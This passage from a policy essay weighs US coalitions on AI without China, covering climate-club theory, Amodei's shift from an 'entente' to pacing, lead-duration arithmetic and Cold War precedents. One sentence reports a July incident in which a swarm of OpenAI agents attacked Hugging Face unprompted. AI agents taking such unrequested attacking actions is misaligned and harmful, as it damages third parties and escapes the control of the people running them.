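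MacCarthy and Schonander would protect the dialogue by limiting it to a modest exchange of technical practices on shared risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. This would make agreement easier, but it would exclude some of the most important questions. Without open-source policy, for example, the two sides could not discuss whether a developer should publish a dangerous model's weights, which is one of the safety questions on which China's decision matters most.

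Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations proposes nearly the opposite, which is to loosen the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Washington has eased controls before to get rare earth magnets, but confirming that China tests its models properly would be harder than confirming a magnet shipment. China could also keep the chips if it later broke the pact. Beijing has been holding back imports even of the H200, so an offer would probably have to include a more advanced chip, which the Trump administration had not agreed to.

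Bessent has taken a third position, in which the two policies run alongside each other. In the interview where he described the military agreement, he also said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That position may work for an incident channel, which is useful between rivals because they distrust each other. It is harder to maintain for an exchange of testing methods, because each side would be helping the other find weaknesses in its own models and perhaps improve them.

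Events in the coming weeks could unsettle this balance. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Trump will host the summit, and his administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The trade truce's main terms expire on 10 January, a few days after a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press the administration for stricter chip controls.

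## The arguments for and against coalitions without China

Bessent's plan to talk to Beijing about AI risk while staying ahead of China assumes that the United States and its partners benefit from cooperating without it. Supporters of such coalitions give several reasons for this, some borrowed from trade and climate policy. Critics have a reply to each, and much of the dispute depends on how long the American lead would last if those ahead slowed down.

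### Starting with a few countries

Governments with similar goals can agree faster and accept more demanding rules than governments with different goals. *The Mythical Liberal Order*, an essay in the American foreign policy magazine *The National Interest*, takes this argument furthest. It holds that a worthwhile solution to most important issues needs only a few countries, "generally fewer than ten".

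A small group can also grow later, and many international organisations start with far fewer members than they eventually hope to have. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that founders who admit others in stages can end up with deeper cooperation than if everyone had negotiated from the start.

A simplified example shows why the order matters. Suppose five countries want rules with a strictness of 10, 8, 5, 5 and 3, on a scale where 0 means no rules. If all five negotiate together and vote, they will probably settle on 5, the middle preference. If the two strictest countries begin alone, they might settle on 8 and then invite the others. The two countries that prefer 5 will join, because 8 is closer to their preference than 0 is. As long as the founders can veto changes, the rules stay at 8 and four countries follow them.

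The fifth country stays out because it prefers no rules to rules at 8. That does little harm if it is a small country with no AI industry. If it is China, the second-largest developer of AI ignores the founders' strict rules.

China joined the World Trade Organization, a Western-built institution, on terms it had not written. It applied to re-enter the world trading system in 1986 and negotiated until it became a member in 2001. The existing members could offer secure access to their markets, which China badly wanted. The network of AI safety institutes has nothing comparable to offer and appears to have published no terms on which China could join.

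### Penalties for staying out

A club might also draw outsiders in by putting those that stay out at a disadvantage. The economist William Nordhaus developed this idea for climate change, where each country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, and so has a reason to leave the cuts to others. AI safety has a similar problem, because a developer that delays a model to test it bears the cost, while everyone benefits if a disaster is avoided.

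In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join an agreement on a minimum carbon price. When membership carried no advantage, no region joined. He then let members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff secured all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100 most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining, and the club achieved very little unless the tariff was close to 10%.

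Denying a country advanced chips hurts it far more than a 3% tariff, but a chip club fits Nordhaus's conditions for success less well than a tariff club does. One condition is that members can penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. Tariffs can meet it because a small tariff often benefits the country that charges it. Chip controls cost the seller money, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 ban. Nordhaus also assumes that governments will change trade law to prohibit retaliation, but China was free to retaliate with rare earths and won concessions by doing so.

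His penalty also ends when a country joins, whereas China would still need an American licence to import an H200 chip even if it adopted the G7's entire code of conduct. A penalty that stays in place whatever a rival does may weaken it, but gives it no reason to accept anyone's rules.

The results at $100 a ton suggest that a coalition can ask for too much. A verified slowdown would probably be a comparably large demand, because it would require the country in second place to stop catching up. Beijing could report serious incidents or test models before release while giving up much less.

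Nordhaus also warns about clubs whose members bargain over how to divide the gains. If three members each get 100 from a shared gain of 300, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the others a better split, and the bargaining can continue without end. A single carbon price avoids this because there is nothing to divide. Pax Silica's main benefits are chips and investment, which members can divide in many ways. The Emirates and Singapore signed the same declarations but got different licensing terms, so each member has a reason to seek its own deal with Washington.

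### Keeping dangerous results among partners

Some AI test results are dangerous to share. Kerry and colleagues point out that AI used to predict the shapes of proteins for drug research can also help to develop biological weapons. To test a model for this risk, testers need to know which steps usually stop an amateur, and their results show which of those steps the model can help with. An allied government could use the results to demand better safeguards, but a hostile one could use them to choose a model for its weapons programme.

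This is a good reason to restrict certain results, but a weaker one for keeping China out of a whole organisation. The safety institutes published their joint tests, while companies arranged access to unreleased models separately. An organisation that included China could work on common methods while smaller groups handled the secrets.

Washington itself evidently doubts that membership proves a government can protect sensitive technology, since it requires chip licences for Singapore.

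### From the "entente" to pacing

The argument that has most influenced the AI industry is that a lead over China gives developers more time to make AI safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out one version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries gave their support, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the same offer than to compete.

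The entente resembles Nordhaus's club in that outsiders lose something valuable and can regain it by joining. But to join, China would have to give up competing with the democracies. By Nordhaus's reasoning, a country facing such a demanding condition is likely to accept the penalty instead.

Amodei still held much of this view in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that used supply chains and export controls against autocracies. In September he changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to.

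He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

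| | October 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of development | Scale up quickly | Slow down, without halting |
| Purpose of the lead | Military superiority and bargaining power | Room to slow down without falling behind |
| Role for China | Accept the coalition's offer once isolated | Possible partner in verified limits |
| Chip controls on China | Yes | Yes |

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still wants to restrict chips and chip-making equipment, prevent the theft of models, and act against unauthorised distillation. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. In a May 2026 paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, his company, Anthropic, argued that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic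 to a Senate committee, called chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits when they lack chips. It has also given up some business for its position. Chhabra said that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only leading AI company to refuse customers anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by companies from China or other restricted regions.

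A lead in AI gives extra time for safety only if the leader slows down, and the American government does not intend to. President Trump answered the September essay by stressing the lead over China and saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Bessent had already told an audience on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, quotes him and argues that the administration should at least raise pacing seriously with Beijing. Without a slowdown, the American lead may still have military or commercial value.

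### How long a lead lasts

A coalition that leads outsiders in AI could slow its own development for a limited time before they caught up. Suppose its lead is four months, meaning that outsiders would need four months at full speed to reach its present level. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in May 2026. If the coalition slows to half speed while outsiders continue at full speed, the gap shrinks by half a month each month, and the outsiders catch up after 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 months.

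If export controls hold the outsiders to 70% of full speed, the gap shrinks by only 0.2 months each month, so a four-month lead lasts 20 months. A lead lasts for its length divided by the difference between the two speeds.

The time until outsiders catch up overstates how much extra time a coalition gains for safety research. If a coalition starts four months ahead and runs at half speed, outsiders catch up after eight months. In those eight months the coalition makes progress that would have taken four months at full speed, so slowing down gains it four extra months. The table gives both figures for this case.

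| Outsiders' speed | Months until they catch up | Extra months for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (full speed) | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Never | No limit |

If outsiders run at full speed, the extra time a coalition gains by slowing down equals its lead, however much it slows. With a four-month lead, outsiders would catch up in eight months if the coalition ran at half speed and in four if it halted completely, but it would gain four months either way. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". To gain a year at half speed, the coalition would also have to hold outsiders to about two-thirds of full speed, and to gain two years, to about 0.58.

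The extra time is very sensitive to how much the controls slow Chinese developers, which nobody has measured. It triples if the outsiders' speed is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The coalition would also have to use up its whole lead to get these results. If it kept two months of that lead, every finite figure in the table would fall by half.

The calculation treats the outsiders' speed as independent of the coalition's, but Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation and published research. Suppose they would manage 0.6 of full speed on their own and gain the other 0.4 by copying. If the coalition slows to half speed, they have half as much new work to copy, so their speed falls to 0.8 and they need 13 months to catch up instead of eight. Copying keeps the lead short when the coalition works at full speed, but it also makes a slowdown less risky than the simple calculation suggests.

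Controls that spur China to make its own chips have the opposite effect. If they hold outsiders to 0.7 for a year and Chinese factories then remove the constraint, the gap shrinks to 1.6 months by the end of that year and closes about three months later. The lead lasts 15 months instead of 20, and the coalition then has no way to slow China again.

The speed of AI development may not stay constant either. If AI increasingly builds its own successors, as Amodei believes, the same four-month lead could mean a much larger gap in ability, and a coalition at half speed would give up more each month. The size of the lead also depends on what is measured. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead on, and by how much. He doubts that a small advantage in models would outweigh factories, energy, engineers and minerals.

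Half speed also requires every leading American company to slow down, since the fastest one sets the coalition's pace. Competition law may forbid the companies to agree on this among themselves. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need support from the US government, which has said that the country can't pause.

An agreement with China would do more to delay its catching up than any plausible tightening of the controls. If both sides slowed to half speed, the gap would stay at four months for as long as the agreement held. If China secretly ran at 0.7 of full speed while the US kept to half, China would need 20 months to catch up, the same as if controls had held it to that speed. A flawed agreement could therefore delay China as long as fairly effective controls would, provided Washington did not give up the controls to get it. China would be reluctant to sign on those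 terms.

### What rules without China leave uncovered

Rules that only American and allied companies follow do not address the dangers of Chinese models. Even Kerry and colleagues, who expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, make an exception for military AI, where the United States and China have to agree first. The same reasoning applies to any danger that starts with the least careful developer.

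Supporters can reply that the most capable systems are American, so rules for American companies cover the greatest dangers first. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, since an agreement among companies in democracies would have applied to OpenAI. A government can also more easily ask another to follow rules that its own companies already obey.

But this coverage lasts only as long as the lead does, which on cybersecurity tasks may be a matter of months. Coverage is therefore a good reason to start without China, but not to plan on continuing without it.

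### Rival institutions, a race and lost goodwill

Critics also say that exclusion backfires by leading China to write its own AI rules and learn to make its own chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as meant to maintain Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance. The plan does end with global coordination, but according to the Indian Express it also keeps the chip controls.

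Beijing was planning for self-sufficiency in chips before the export controls, and given its ambitions, it might have founded a body like WAICO even if every Western forum had admitted China. WAICO and China's growing chip industry therefore support the critics less than they seem to. China did set up a safety institute after the Bletchley invitation, which suggests that inclusion can still have an effect.

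A related objection is that coalitions against China speed up the race they are meant to win. International relations scholars call this a *security dilemma*. One country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival can't be sure the step is defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less secure. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a Current Affairs essay, applies the argument to Amodei and accuses him of a "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

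In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He thinks nobody knows how to control an AI that outperforms people at most work, so whoever builds one first loses along with everyone else. If he is right, a lead is useful only if the leader stops before building such an AI. The US and Chinese governments would then each have reason to restrain their own companies, whatever the other did.

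The usual answer is that China is already racing, as Bessent suggested when he said the Chinese won't pause. He may be right. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with each other, so they would have commercial reasons to hurry even if relations with Washington were excellent. But neither government had publicly offered to slow down if the other did, so his claim remains untested, and Beijing can make the same claim about Washington.

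The language of the debate may make such an offer harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study that found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The writer admits that the study was about the public, not leaders, and Xi has continued to meet Trump despite much harsher language from American officials.

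Coalitions without China can also lose Washington goodwill in other countries. Kumari notes that other governments have less say over AI rules if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) argues that Pax Silica's members still depend on minerals from countries outside the group, and that leaving those countries out creates a gap that rivals can fill. It proposes a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals, so that they gain more than a market for raw ore.

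The Atlantic Council also notes that the Emirates, India and Singapore objected to the Diffusion Rule, which placed them in its second tier. All three later joined Pax Silica, although China was not in it. This suggests that third countries mind their own exclusion much more than China's. An American coalition could therefore keep most of its goodwill abroad while excluding China, if it treated the remaining countries well and didn't demand that they cut ties with Beijing.

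### Three precedents

Western governments have used coalitions to withhold technology before. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and soon extended its controls to China. CoCom had no treaty. Its members, 17 by the end, agreed on common lists of controlled goods and had to approve exceptions unanimously.

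CoCom's export controls probably helped keep Soviet computing behind. At the end of the 1960s Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of continuing their own main designs, and copying left them a generation behind. So a coalition can hold back a large, scientifically advanced rival for decades. But the controls leaked, most notoriously when a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools in the early 1980s that could make quieter submarine propellers. The allies also resisted when Washington asked for tighter controls. From 1952 they restricted trade with China more than trade with the Soviet Union, but in 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions because it wanted the trade.

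China trades far more with CoCom's former members than the Soviet Union did, so a coalition could withhold more from China but could also lose more by doing so. CoCom is a weaker precedent for refusing to talk to China. While it operated, Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles, and in December 1987, a few months after the Toshiba scandal broke, they signed a treaty eliminating an entire class of them. After the Cold War, the members closed CoCom, and Russia joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

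The Wolf Amendment more closely resembles excluding China from rule-making. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without specific authorisation. A later exception lets NASA cooperate if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology or information. China completed its own space station in 2022 and, with Russia, is recruiting partners for a lunar base that competes with the American-led Artemis programme.

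Critics of exclusion often cite this history, but China had approved its plan for a station in 1992, and the International Space Station was nearly finished when the amendment passed. The amendment did not create the Chinese programme, though it may have removed a chance to slow or shape it. The amendment has also hindered American scientists. In 2023, NASA needed special clearance before researchers it funds could apply to study the Moon rocks that China had brought back three years earlier. Exceptions have been made when both sides needed them. In 2021, NASA exchanged orbital data with China so that their spacecraft would not collide around Mars.

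The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best precedent for a coalition that draws outsiders in. It banned members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and later from importing non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they met the treaty's limits were exempt. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. China, which had held out for financial help, joined in 1991, and India joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

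Nordhaus, drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, says that the few treaties that have persuaded countries to do much more for a global good all had outside penalties of this kind. Under the Montreal Protocol, China faced a penalty that it could end by changing its conduct, and it received time and money to do so. American AI policy has not offered China time or money.

AI is a harder case. Only a few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and no country expected the chemicals to help it win wars. China was also much poorer in 1991, and its refrigerator exporters would have lost a growing market if it had stayed out of the treaty. A similar offer on AI would have to overcome Beijing's belief that the technology is vital to its security.

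### Open membership on conditions

Some proposals would keep the coalition's advantage but let China join under published terms. China Books Review's *Before parity* assumes that China will eventually match the United States and recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation." On this view, Washington has a short period to influence the rules and should not rush to exploit its lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on an economics blog, would extend the lead to gain time and bargaining power. It would also fund technology to verify agreements between governments that distrust each other, so that cooperation remains possible later.

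Both depend on the coalition deciding what it would accept from China. It could ask Chinese developers to test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders check that the tests took place, and report serious incidents. In return, China might get a vote on testing standards, early warning of flaws in American models, or easier licences for chips below an agreed limit. China would give up something, but much less than under the 2024 entente.

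A club can set different terms for different members. Iverson's *Tiered Climate Clubs* (2024) extends Nordhaus's model with a second tier, whose members must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. This gives the first tier a reason to raise its own carbon price, because doing so raises the price required of the second tier. In Iverson's calculations, the stable first tier is the United States and the European Union, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. An AI version might ask China to meet a fixed share of the testing that American companies accept, so that American companies could increase Chinese testing by accepting more themselves.

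This would fail if the United States did not commit itself first, because a fraction of zero commitments is zero. The White House process for showing the government new models was still voluntary in 2026. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would honour the terms, and the US reversals on exports of the H20 and H200 chips give it little reason to. A treaty would be more reliable but hard to get through the Senate.

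China might therefore be slow to accept even a good offer. Publishing the offer could still be worthwhile, because other governments could see what Beijing was refusing, and Chinese scientists who want stronger safety rules could argue at home for accepting it.

### Inclusion limited to narrow topics

Governments could also set aside the question of who belongs to a coalition and choose topics on which rivals can work together safely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging each topic by whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable.

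Verification here means checking what another country is doing with AI, such as whether a data centre is training a larger model than its government has declared. Both sides can study verification methods without showing each other their models, and both have an interest in methods that work because each will want to catch the other cheating. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident or store the weights of a dangerous model. Joint tests of whether models help people make biological weapons would do much worse by the same criteria, because the partners would have to discuss which steps in making such weapons are hard.

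The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for cooperating on verification during the Cold War. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, to see whether their methods could reliably estimate the size of a blast. The countries had signed two treaties on nuclear explosions in the 1970s, but the US Senate did not approve them until 1990, partly because of doubts about verification.

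On AI, Camp and Bachman recommend including more engineers and company experts in unofficial talks with China, and having American national laboratories organise some of them. They work at one of those laboratories, Sandia, which has a centre for this kind of work, so they are not neutral about who should do it. If relations with China become too poor, they recommend that Washington pursue international rules with Britain and Japan instead.

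Critics can fairly say that narrow topics leave out the most important question, how fast to develop AI. An agreement on how to report incidents would not slow anyone down. But Amodei's third step requires a way to verify that China is complying, and no method is ready for use. American and Chinese researchers could start developing one before their governments decide whether they want an agreement, and without exchanging any chips or models.
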